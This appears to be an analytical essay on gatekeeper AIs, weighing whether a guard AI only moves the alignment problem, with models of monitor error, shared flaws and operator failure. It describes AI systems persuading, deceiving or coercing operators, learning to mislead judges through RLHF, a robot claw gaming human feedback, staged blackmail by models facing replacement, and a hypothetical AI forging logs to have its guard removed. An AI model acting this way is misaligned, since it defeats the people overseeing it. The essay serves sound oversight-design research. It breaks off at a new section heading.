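# Does a gatekeeper AI solve the alignment problem or only move it?

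## What a gatekeeper AI is and what the objection claims

A gatekeeper AI is an AI system that watches other AI systems and can block what they do. Proposals range from a program that keeps a driverless car under the speed limit to a machine that stops anyone on Earth from building a dangerous rival. An AI seems a natural choice of guard because AI systems act faster than people can follow, and often in ways people cannot understand. The usual objection is that someone then has to watch the guard. In its strongest form, the objection is that a gatekeeper only moves the problem of dangerous AI from one machine to another.

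The alignment problem is how to make a capable AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and how to know that it does. Developers train today's leading systems by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing the systems rule by rule. A good score shows only that the system behaves well on the cases they tried. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni give an example of what can go wrong. A self-driving car that keeps learning after its sale will notice that the human drivers around it break the speed limit, and it may learn to do the same. Nobody intended this, but a speed camera would at least reveal it. If a system is clever enough to tell a test from real use, however, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is aligned, and finding out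 whether it is aligned may be as hard as aligning it.

### Two kinds of guard

The more modest guard is a filter between one AI and the world. The AI it checks, called the watched system, proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the guard approves it. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, set out to build such a guard. Its announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), describes a gatekeeper that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. (The programme has since changed course, and Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before.) The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific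 Director* connects with the same idea, could also serve as a filter. A filter has operators, who configure it, receive its reports, and can overrule, retrain or remove it.

The more ambitious guard watches everyone to stop any other AI from gaining power, whoever builds it and wherever. The physicist Max Tegmark calls one such machine the Gatekeeper in his book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the scenario. People create a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, whose goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than people are common, and technological progress stalls permanently.

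These two guards make very different demands on their builders. A filter for a power grid requires detailed knowledge of power grids, but it monitors only one system, and operators can replace it if it is faulty. The world guard must outmatch every AI that anyone might build, including in secret. If its makers can switch it off, anyone who wants to build a rival could use the same switch. An argument against one of these guards may therefore not apply to the other.

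### From the AI nanny to the AI Guardians

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early defence of the world guard in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He was worried about the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence whose outcome nobody can predict. He thought that people could not stop the technology and did not yet know how to steer it, so he proposed an AI nanny that would delay the Singularity while they learned. The nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance, a massive force of robots, and goals written in by its programmers. These goals include a strong inhibition against changing them or rapidly altering its own intelligence, a duty to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a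 Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel's later journal article, also allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity for ever.

Goertzel's 2011 essay bases the case for an AI nanny on five premises. Four concern technology in general: nobody can practicably halt its progress, it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, people are losing the ability to keep track of it, and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. The remaining premise, the only one that bears directly on alignment, is that a nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good Singularity. The nanny is easier because it stays more or less as its makers built it. An AI that rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent must keep its goals intact through every rewrite, and nobody knows how to ensure that.

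Goertzel had already heard most of the obvious objections, and the replies vary in quality. Goertzel sees no automatic reason for the nanny to become a tyrant, because greed and corruption are facts about human psychology, and a machine designed to favour certain goals need not swap them for others. If its makers state the goals badly, the nanny might refuse correction, which Goertzel calls a tough problem without a perfect solution. The goals include open-mindedness towards people who think the nanny has misread its instructions, but Goertzel grants that it could misread that goal too. The builders might also put in a secret override, which Goertzel thinks an open, international project would make less likely. Goertzel replies only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody spots a fatal flaw just after the machine starts up.

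In 2011, Goertzel expected advanced AI to come from architectures with explicitly written goals, but he conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be a more serious problem if its designers understood its inner workings poorly. That concession matters more now because today's leading systems are trained networks, which are much closer to the poorly understood case.

The Etzionis' "AI Guardians" are more modest. Their articles propose dividing AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which keep the operational ones within the law and their users' values. Some Guardians would act as filters, such as a monitor in a self-driving car. Others would investigate after the fact. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) imagine a bank whose lending program rejects black applicants with credit scores as good as those of white applicants it accepts. The bank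 says it told the programmers to leave race out. A court needs to know whether the bank is lying or the program learned from its data to use race as a stand-in for something else. No human expert can find the answer by examining the program, so the Etzionis propose an AI interrogator.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* argues that a Guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. The paper compares the Guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects and still quite reliable. But an appliance has no way to misreport its current to a breaker and nothing to gain by doing so. A simple guard may do very well when it can measure something that the watched system cannot fake. If it has to judge plans, explanations or computer code that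 the watched system wrote, keeping it from being outwitted is most of the problem. Etzioni and Etzioni expect that Guardians will have to become smarter as the operational programs they oversee improve.

The Etzionis say that humans should guard the Guardians, with the ultimate say over both kinds of program and an off-switch within easy reach for every one. *Keeping AI Legal* traces the question of who guards the guards to the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned that a wife would first seduce the guards meant to keep her faithful, and admits, "We have no new answer to this question". But relying on humans is hard to reconcile with the Etzionis' reasons for wanting Guardians. They argue that operational programs change too fast for people to monitor and are too opaque for people to read. If so, the people in charge of the off-switch will often have only information from the programs themselves.

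Openness is another possible answer. A commentator named Watney, in the R Street Institute's *Experts*, suggests publishing the Guardians' inputs and functions, so that "everyone watches the watcher". With more people checking, mistakes would probably be easier to catch and a secret override harder to hide. But publication would also let a monitored system study the Guardians and practice evading them.

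In a recent post on an online forum about AI safety, the writer describes a "gatekeeper" AI with all the computing power it needs and full access to the internet, whose job is to keep any other AI from gaining power. The writer then says that a simple question defeats the idea, "Who watches the watcher?" The proposed remedy is to train the gatekeeper in a simulated internet against a "terminator" AI that tries to shut it down. This training might make the gatekeeper formidable, but it would not show what the gatekeeper will do outside the simulation.

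### The objection in four premises

"Who watches the watcher?" is a question, and a question cannot be refuted. Turned into an argument it runs as follows.

1. A capable AI system can persuade, deceive or pressure the people who run a guard.
2. Those people can overrule or remove the guard, so whoever misleads them defeats it.
3. A guard that does not depend on them must resist being fooled or recruited on its own.
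4. Showing that a capable AI has this property is the alignment problem again.

The argument is a dilemma about whom the guard answers to. If it answers to people, it is corrigible, which means that it accepts correction or shutdown by those in charge. A watched system can then get around the guard without defeating it, for instance by convincing the operators that the guard is malfunctioning. If the guard does not answer to people, it has to be incorruptible without outside help, so that nobody can bribe, fool, recruit or improperly alter it into failing at its task. To establish that about a capable AI, its makers would have to know how it will behave under pressures they have never tried on it, which is the same knowledge they lacked about the watched system. The Etzionis' Guardians face the first problem because they have an off-switch that deceived operators could use. Goertzel's nanny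 faces the second because its goals are locked, so its builders can do little about its defects once it is running.

A gatekeeper can also defer to people on some matters and refuse them on others. *Keeping AI Legal* sketches such a design for cars, in which passengers may override the program at will, but if someone overrides it and then drives dangerously, the program steers to the side of the road and stops. This kind of guard still faces both sides of the dilemma, because its safety is limited by the operators' information when it defers and by its own judgement when it refuses. The split can still be very useful if the designer gives each decision to whichever of the two, guard or operators, is harder to deceive about it.

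Some of the premises are stronger than others. It is easy to accept that a capable system can mislead people, but this does not establish how often it will succeed against people who expect the attempt. The claim that whoever misleads the operators defeats the guard assumes that the operators can remove the guard quickly, and on evidence that the watched system can supply. The premise about the independent guard is close to a truism. The objection therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, which equates a trustworthy guard with a solution to alignment. That premise implies that the guard is no easier to build than the thing it replaces, whereas Goertzel claims that it is significantly easier.

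Definitions can't settle whether a gatekeeper is easier to align than the AI it guards against. It may be easier because its task may be narrow. It does not have to cure diseases or run a company, and it can block any action it is unsure about. Blocking everything would make it useless, but in most applications it would be safe. However, the guard's judgement has to withstand an intelligent adversary, and telling dangerous actions from harmless ones may require nearly all the understanding of human purposes that makes alignment hard. How far these arguments apply depends on what the guard has to check, so the answer may differ between a guard for an electricity grid and one for the whole world.

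### Three readings of the conclusion

Even if the premises are roughly right, it is unclear what follows from them, because "the guard only moves the problem" can mean three things.

The objection can mean that adding a gatekeeper achieves nothing, because people who had one AI they could not vouch for now have two. This report calls that relocation, which means replacing one unsolved problem with another that is just as hard.

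Moving the problem can also make it easier to solve. The makers still have to vouch for an AI, but the gatekeeper is easier to vouch for. This is a reduction, which replaces a problem with an easier one whose solution also solves the first. Mathematicians and engineers routinely use reductions, and they are accepted as a way of solving problems.

It can also mean that the guard doesn't solve the problem but is still worth having, just as a door lock is worth having even though some burglars can get past it. On this reading, the guard is an imperfect layer of protection, and its value depends on how many dangerous actions it stops and what drawbacks it has.

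An example from Scientific American's *The Most Important Unsolved Problem in Computer Science* illustrates the difference between relocating a problem and reducing it. An author is planning a tour of ten cities on a fixed travel budget. There are 3,628,800 orders in which to visit them, and every route the author tries is too expensive. Then an agent sends a route that is supposed to fit the budget. Although finding such a route is hard, the author can check this one in a few minutes by confirming that it includes all ten cities and adding up eleven fares. The author does not have to trust the agent, either. A lazy or dishonest agent can waste the author's time but cannot get a bad route past this check, provided that the fares come from the airlines and not from the agent. The problem has been reduced because the author can do a simple check instead of judging the agent's competence and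 honesty.

Suppose the author instead asks for the cheapest route, and the agent sends one back and says it is the cheapest. Adding up the fares no longer helps, since the total doesn't show whether any of the millions of other routes costs less. Nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no cheaper route exists, so the author must either redo the search or trust the agent. Hiring a second agent to vouch for the first would only relocate the problem, because the author would then have to trust two people and have no better way to check either.

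The P versus NP question is whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* still lists it as unsolved in November 2026. In practice, finding an answer can be far harder than checking it, even for an AI. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that had stood for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. An attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages and was unreadable. Yet several independent checks have confirmed the proof, and none of them required anyone to judge Claude's intentions.

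So a weaker system can sometimes check a far stronger one's work, but most actions do not come with a proof. There is a short, decisive check for whether a route fits the budget, but nobody knows such a check for whether it is the cheapest. Checking whether an action will lead to disaster may resemble either case, depending on the action. A command that would push a power line over its rated load is easy to recognise. It is harder to recognise the danger in a plan to reorganise a company's computer systems if that danger lies in what the plan makes possible a year later. The objection is strongest when the gatekeeper can answer its question only by a full search or by taking someone's word.

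### The arithmetic of an imperfect layer

If a guard is only a layer, one can at least ask how thick it is. Take invented but not absurd numbers. The guard misses 10% of dangerous attempts. It catches the other 90% and reports them to the operators, who wrongly overrule 5% of the catches, perhaps because the watched system had a good story ready. The attempts that get through are those the guard missed plus those the operators waved on:

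0.10 + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145, or 14.5%.

The guard stops 85.5% of attempts, all of which would have succeeded without it. Anyone who says that the guard gains nothing has to explain why these numbers can't be achieved.

However, this layer gives much less protection against a watched system that can try more than once. If the system makes ten attempts, each with an independent 14.5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.855^10, or about 0.21. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 79%.

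The guard can still provide long-run protection if the first catch the operators uphold stops the watched system for good. Either the system's first attempt gets through, with probability 14.5%, or the guard catches it, the operators agree, and there is no second attempt. The chance of at least one success therefore stays at 14.5%, however many attempts the system had planned. Most of the long-run protection comes from this rule rather than from the guard's accuracy.

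The calculation leaves out the harm the rule does when a guard raises a false alarm. The Etzionis mention that owners of cars with automatic emergency brakes complain of sudden, needless stops that endanger the cars behind. If every upheld alarm shuts down a valuable system for good, operators who have seen a few false alarms will be more willing to overrule the next one, and the 5% figure will rise.

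A worse problem is that the calculation treats the guard's errors and the operators' errors as independent, when they will often have a common cause. Suppose the guard judges actions by reading an activity log, the operators check the same log when they review a catch, and the watched system has found a way to falsify it. The guard then passes actions it should block. If it does catch one, the operators see nothing wrong in the log and overrule the guard. Both error rates rise to nearly 100% together. The shutdown rule doesn't help, because it takes effect only after the operators uphold a catch, and they won't uphold any.

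Let *q* be the chance that the watched system can use such a flaw, and assume that the flaw always works. With the shutdown rule in force, the chance of at least one success becomes *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.145. The table compares the original guard with one that misses only 1% of attempts.

| Chance that a shared flaw exists (*q*) | Guard misses 10% | Guard misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.5% | 6% |
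| 10% | 23% | 15% |
| 20% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 57% | 53% |

The better guard cuts the risk by more than half if the guard and the operators have no shared flaw, but barely reduces it if there is a 50% chance that they share one. However good the guard becomes, the risk never falls below *q*, the chance of a shared flaw. The way to lower *q* is to give the guard and the operators separate sources of evidence, so that one forgery cannot fool both.

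These problems are hard to see in the measured error rates. Testers arrive at a figure like 10% by trying many kinds of attack and counting the misses. But a watched system doesn't choose its attack at random from the testers' list. If all the misses are of one kind, a system that discovers that kind will succeed every time, even if the guard's average error rate looks acceptable. And a flaw that no tester has thought of won't show up in the measured error rate of either the guard or the operators.

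## Operators who can be persuaded, deceived or pressured

The assumption that operators wrongly overrule only 5% of a guard's catches was a guess. According to the objection's first premise, the true figure could be far higher when the watched system is capable and is trying to get past the guard. Such a system could influence an operator's judgement in four different ways.

Persuasion changes what the operator thinks should be done, sometimes through an honest argument. Deception supplies false evidence, so even an operator who reasons carefully can reach the wrong conclusion. Under coercion, the operator may know that the action is dangerous but approve it because they fear the consequences of refusing. Fatigue can also lead to bad approvals, even without an adversary, because an operator who has seen four hundred harmless requests in a week may approve the next one without reading it.

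These differences affect which remedies work. A warning may help an operator resist persuasion, but it does little for one who is looking at a forged record, or for one who is being blackmailed and already knows about the threat. We can therefore infer little about the other three from findings about persuasion, which researchers have studied most.

### The AI-box role plays

The best-known evidence that operators can be persuaded comes from a game. Some people who worried about dangerous AI proposed keeping it in a "box", a sealed computer with only a text link to its makers, and were sure they could refuse to let it out. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to play the AI against them in a private chat of at least two hours. The other player, a human called the Gatekeeper, would be paid for keeping the box closed. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean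 in July for $20, and persuaded both to open the box.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterwards forbid the AI player to offer real money or win by a verbal trick. The AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. The Gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. Neither player may ever reveal what was said. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article, quotes Yudkowsky on three later games against people who had offered thousands of dollars in stakes. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two and stopped playing.

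Three wins in five games is very little to go on, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five Gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the AI player's success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, and they were in fact self-selected. Yudkowsky at first accepted only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, while the later three seemed merely curious. Other players have reported wins for both sides. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, claims two wins as the AI, and a commenter under *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* claims never to have lost as Gatekeeper. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can judge whether the same approach would work on a different person.

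The rules also distort the result, in both directions. They help the AI player by giving the Gatekeeper sole authority and forbidding any consultation with friends. If the Gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week. If the Gatekeeper tests one of the AI's claims, the AI player announces the result, so the Gatekeeper has no independent evidence. But the AI player is only a human with one evening to play, and cannot make real offers or threats. The success rate against real operators could therefore be much lower or much higher than in the game.

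Some critics doubt that a competent Gatekeeper should ever lose. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay on an AI safety forum, points out that "Just Say No" is a winning strategy and that prison guards seldom free prisoners who are cleverer than they are. It explains Gatekeepers' losses by saying that people who enjoy strange arguments about AI and readily change their minds make bad guards. One reader replied that prison guards who release someone are almost certain to suffer for it, and that most prisoners have little to offer them. Another answered that whoever released a real AI might also face arrest, although the game lets the AI player declare that the Gatekeeper won't.

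The critics are probably right about the game, since a person who wants nothing from the AI can win by sitting through two hours of conversation. Operators, however, run an AI because they want something from it, and refusing everything it produces would defeat the purpose. Overseeing a gatekeeper AI also differs from guarding a box, because the gatekeeper sometimes blocks harmless actions and somebody has to correct it. If operators never overruled the AI guard, nobody could talk them into doing so, and on the earlier numbers the chance that a dangerous attempt succeeds would fall from 14.5% to 10%. But the guard would then be in effect independent of its operators, and safety would depend entirely on whether it is incorruptible.

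Yudkowsky later generalised the claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, available on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, which states that "the human operators are not secure systems". He argues by analogy that a person from the thirteenth century could study the complete design of an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design exploits physical laws that nobody knew then. People also understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest. A far more intelligent system might therefore influence an operator in ways that the operator would not recognise even while watching them happen.

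This is a good reason not to rely entirely on an operator's firmness against a vastly superior mind. But it gives no failure rate and no level of capability at which the danger begins. The essay also concedes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, which suggests making the operator's decision as simple as possible.

### What the persuasion trials measured

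Since 2025, large randomised trials have provided much better evidence about persuasion than the role plays did. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move those opponents 26.5 points.

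Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. But two versions of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained the newer one further. Operators therefore cannot infer a system's persuasiveness from its size, and an update could make a familiar system considerably more persuasive.

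In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Yet when the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become significantly more persuasive. Fact-checking would therefore catch many false statements without necessarily making the models less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the work, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

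Rand, Hause Lin and others found smaller effects where people had firmer views. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they matched 2,306 Americans with chatbots that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at two to three points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. The shift reached double digits in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had made up their minds. Operators may likewise be quite certain that a dangerous AI should not go free but have no view on whether a particular change to a server is safe.

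In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment, and 19.7 in another, than people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

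Signing a petition involves little risk, whereas overruling a guard could get an operator fired, so the size of this effect probably does not carry over, although the pattern might. A watched system would not have to persuade an operator who trusts the guard if a colleague already thought the guard was too strict and needed only a little encouragement to overrule it. The finding also suggests that an organisation could be badly misled if it tested its staff by asking their opinions after a conversation with the system, instead of watching what they approved.

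None of these figures is the probability that an operator will give in. Suppose an operator approves an action only when at least 95% confident that it is safe. A ten-point shift would change the decision of an operator who starts at 88% but not of one who starts at 60%. On this model, persuasion does the most damage in borderline cases, which are also the cases a guard is most likely to refer to its operators.

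### Operators who expect the attempt

A trained operator would know that the system might be trying to manipulate them. Two trials in 2026 tested how much such knowledge protects people. In one, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same chatbot about one of 60 policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Participants who received no warning shifted their views by 12.6 points. A label stating that the content was AI-generated did not reduce the shift, which was 13.1 points among those who saw it. Participants who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal, shifted by 6.3 points.

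Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that AI can have motives of its own and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In one experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference. This matters for a guard's operators, who can only be given a general warning because nobody can show them a watched system's secret aims.

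About half the effect remained in people who had been warned. Professional operators might resist better, because the participants had only a few lines of text to prepare them and nothing to lose by changing their minds. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it, and an operator would see the same one on every shift. Their chatbot also had no information about which participants had been warned, whereas a monitored system might well have that information about its operators and adapt to it.

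Warnings had much less effect in a trial about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 readers choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Telling participants about the promotion in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chance alone would produce 20%, so the warning and labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's effect.

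Warnings worked for politics but not for books, perhaps because the shoppers had little reason to resist. A sponsored book could be as good as any other, and most shoppers probably had no particular title in mind to defend. An operator has strong reason to resist, but often has no independent opinion on the technical question. If so, warnings should help operators most when they have their own grounds for a judgement, and least when the watched system is their main source of information about the case.

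Salvi and colleagues also tested a chatbot that was told to conceal its promotion of sponsored books. Only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias, compared with 22.3% of those whose chatbot promoted the books without hiding it. But concealment also made the chatbot less effective. The share of users who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, which was still double the rate expected by chance. An organisation that shuts a system down for good after one detected attempt at manipulation could therefore stop the clumsy attempts and make the rest less effective.

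Operators can also be too suspicious. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of academic economists, under instructions not to deceive anyone. It still persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. Similarly, operators who distrust everything a watched system produces will dismiss its correct reports that the guard has made a mistake. This makes them hard to fool but much less useful as a check on the guard.

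All these trials used ordinary volunteers and short conversations. None tested trained staff whose job is to refuse and who deal for months with a system that has its own aims. The trials support the claim that today's AI systems can influence people who expect them to try, but they do not show that the systems can reliably get such people to make a decision they have good reason to avoid.

### Work that looks right

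A system can mislead its overseers without talking to them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from 2017. Researchers tried to train a robot claw to grasp objects. Instead of programming a measure of success, they showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which came closer to the goal. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People approved of what they saw, so the training reinforced this behavior. The system could have learned this without any notion of a judge or any wish to deceive one.

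Expecting manipulation would not have helped those judges much, because a single camera angle did not show depth. The researchers noticed the problem and helped the judges by adding visual cues that made depth easy to judge. Such a fix is simple once somebody knows about the flaw, but finding the flaw required a person who could tell some other way that the claw was empty. Operators who review a complicated plan or a large piece of software may have no other way to check.

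Language models can also learn to mislead the people who judge them. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, using difficult questions from a set called QuALITY and programming tasks from a set called APPS. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their mistakes more convincing, even though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

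These models are now old, and the judges were in a hurry. With unlimited time and good tools, experts would presumably catch many more of the errors. But an operator reviewing a blocked action often has only a few minutes too, and the work comes from a system that was rewarded in training for whatever people approved. Training can make operators more sceptical, but they need more than scepticism to find the fault in a program. The result therefore applies to trained operators better than the persuasion trials do.

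In a later experiment within the 2025 persuasion trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had open-source chatbots always send the highest-scoring reply. This made the chatbots 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Persuasion was the goal here, whereas the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' work were unintended. In both cases, selecting outputs by how people reacted to them increased that reaction without improving accuracy.

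*AGI Ruin* gives a general reason to expect this. Human judges make systematic errors, so a system that learns perfectly what they will approve also learns their errors. The highest scores may then go to outputs that are wrong in ways the judges overlook. How much this matters depends on how strongly training optimizes for approval and how good the judges are. The argument gives no reason to think that judges will fail on questions they can settle by measurement.

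Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is a milder product of the same pressure. Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted a flattering model more and became more convinced that they were in the right. The participants were ordinary users seeking advice, so the result does not show how a trained reviewer would react. It does suggest a problem with relying on operators to notice manipulation. People look for it in arguments they dislike, so an operator who already suspects the guard of being overcautious may see nothing wrong with a system that agrees.

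### Threats and tired operators

The evidence on coercion is thinner. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a simulation of a company in which models that faced replacement blackmailed an executive. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave such tests out of their collection because the tests are "highly staged", and concentrate on behaviour that surprised researchers who were studying something else. Staged tests are still useful because they let an operator find out what a system would do with both a motive and an opportunity, without waiting for that situation to arise naturally. They do not show how often it would arise in practice. Because the executive was fictional, the simulation also could not show whether a real one would have given in.

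An operator who expects a threat still faces the same harm for defying it, so training operators protects against coercion less than the way the organisation is set up. If no single person can overrule the guard, blackmailing one operator is not enough. If staff can report a threat without being punished for what it would expose, they have a better option than obeying. Coercion is also risky for the system that tries it, because a threat reveals the system's hostility, and one honest report may be enough to have it shut down. Skilled persuasion, by contrast, leaves the operator feeling well informed.

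Operator fatigue may be a more common danger than blackmail. Suppose a watched system takes 10,000 actions a day, one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and the guard stops 90% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones. In ten days it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be genuine. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take an operator more than eight hours a day. If the operator instead approved every flagged action without reading it, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time but would let every dangerous action through.

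Warning operators about manipulation does not help if they ignore the alarms, but the guard's designers can help a great deal by reducing false alarms. If the guard stopped only one harmless action in 10,000, it would raise about one alarm a day, and roughly one in twelve would be genuine. An operator could review each alarm carefully and would see enough genuine ones to stay interested. But a guard adjusted to raise fewer false alarms will usually miss more dangerous actions. Designers who consider only the guard's own accuracy may therefore choose a setting that raises too many false alarms for its operators to be useful.

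### What the protections leave open

The simplest protection is to forbid conversation between the watched system and the operators. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model, by 41% for one model and 52% for another. The message alone therefore had between 66% and 71% of the conversations' effect. Forbidding conversation would also prevent a system from building up a relationship over months, which trials of nine-minute chats cannot measure. It would not have helped with the robot claw, whose judges saw only video clips.

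Operators could go further and refuse to read anything the watched system wrote. For a power grid, they could base their decisions on instruments the system cannot touch, which would make their task fairly close to tic-tac-toe. Refusing is much harder when the system designs clinical trials or writes software, because its written work is the reason for having it, and somebody must eventually read that work and act on it. If another AI reads it first and passes on a summary, the operators are safer only to the extent that the watched system cannot fool that AI.

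Yudkowsky suggested variants of the role play in which the AI has to persuade a committee, but had no time to run them. Suppose a committee has three operators, each with a 30% chance of being fooled, independently of the others. The chance of a wrong decision is 21.6% if a majority can overrule the guard, and 2.7% if all three must agree. Unanimity also makes coercion much harder, since a blackmailer would need leverage over all three operators.

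Shared evidence would undo this benefit, just as it does for a guard and its operators. If one falsified report convinces either all three or none, the chance is 30% under both rules. Unanimity also makes the guard's false alarms harder to overturn. If each operator recognises a false alarm 80% of the time, all three will do so only 51% of the time, and about half of the false alarms will stand. Committees may also make fatigue worse if each member assumes that the others have read the file.

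Rotating operators limits how long a system can work on any one person, and a replacement may notice something a predecessor had come to accept. But it also gives the system more people to try. If any operator on duty can overrule the guard alone, and each has an independent 5% chance of being won over, the chance that at least one of twenty will give in is about 64%. Rotation works better when operators must decide jointly, because the system then gains little from winning over the most susceptible one. New operators may also be easier to deceive, even if they are harder to charm, because they know less about what is normal.

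A compulsory delay could achieve some of the same benefit without new staff. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, so most of it had faded. Few operators could wait that long, and an hour or a night may achieve much less. A delay also gives operators time to consult someone else or obtain a second measurement, but it does not correct a false record.

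Rules fixed in advance are the strongest protection against persuasion, because they settle how a decision will be made before any persuading happens. For example, a rule might forbid an operator to overrule the guard unless two instruments beyond the watched system's reach both show that the blocked action is harmless. The system's arguments then have no bearing on the decision. Threats would not help it much either, provided that the equipment enforces the rule and the operator cannot break it.

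But the people who write the rules cannot foresee every case. If they allow no exceptions, the guard's mistakes will sometimes have serious consequences, and somebody will ask for a way to overrule it. If they do allow exceptions, whoever grants them becomes the target for persuasion. A rule also has to name the facts the decision depends on. A system that can no longer influence the operator's opinion still has a reason to interfere with those facts. If it succeeds, an operator who follows the rule will overrule the guard without having been persuaded.

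## The power to overrule the guard, and false evidence against it

Operators who act only on what their instruments show are hard to persuade, but a watched system could still mislead them by tampering with those instruments. It would gain most by faking evidence against the guard, because operators who stop trusting the guard will ignore all its warnings.

Suppose a company uses one AI to maintain its servers and a guard AI to approve or block each change. After the guard blocks several changes in a week, the maintenance AI sends the operators logs of the guard's past activity. In the logs, the guard approves dangerous changes by a third AI over several months and then deletes the records. The operators should replace the guard if the logs are genuine, but if the logs are fake, suspending it would give the forger what it wanted.

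According to the objection's second premise, operators can overrule or remove the guard, so whoever misleads them defeats it. Operators do have this power over any guard with an off-switch, but the watched system can exploit it only if three conditions hold: it can produce evidence that the operators will act on, it misleads enough of them to get a decision, and it is still running after the guard has gone. An organisation can change all three conditions. It can also give up the off-switch, which makes the premise false but has serious drawbacks.

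### Proper and improper correction

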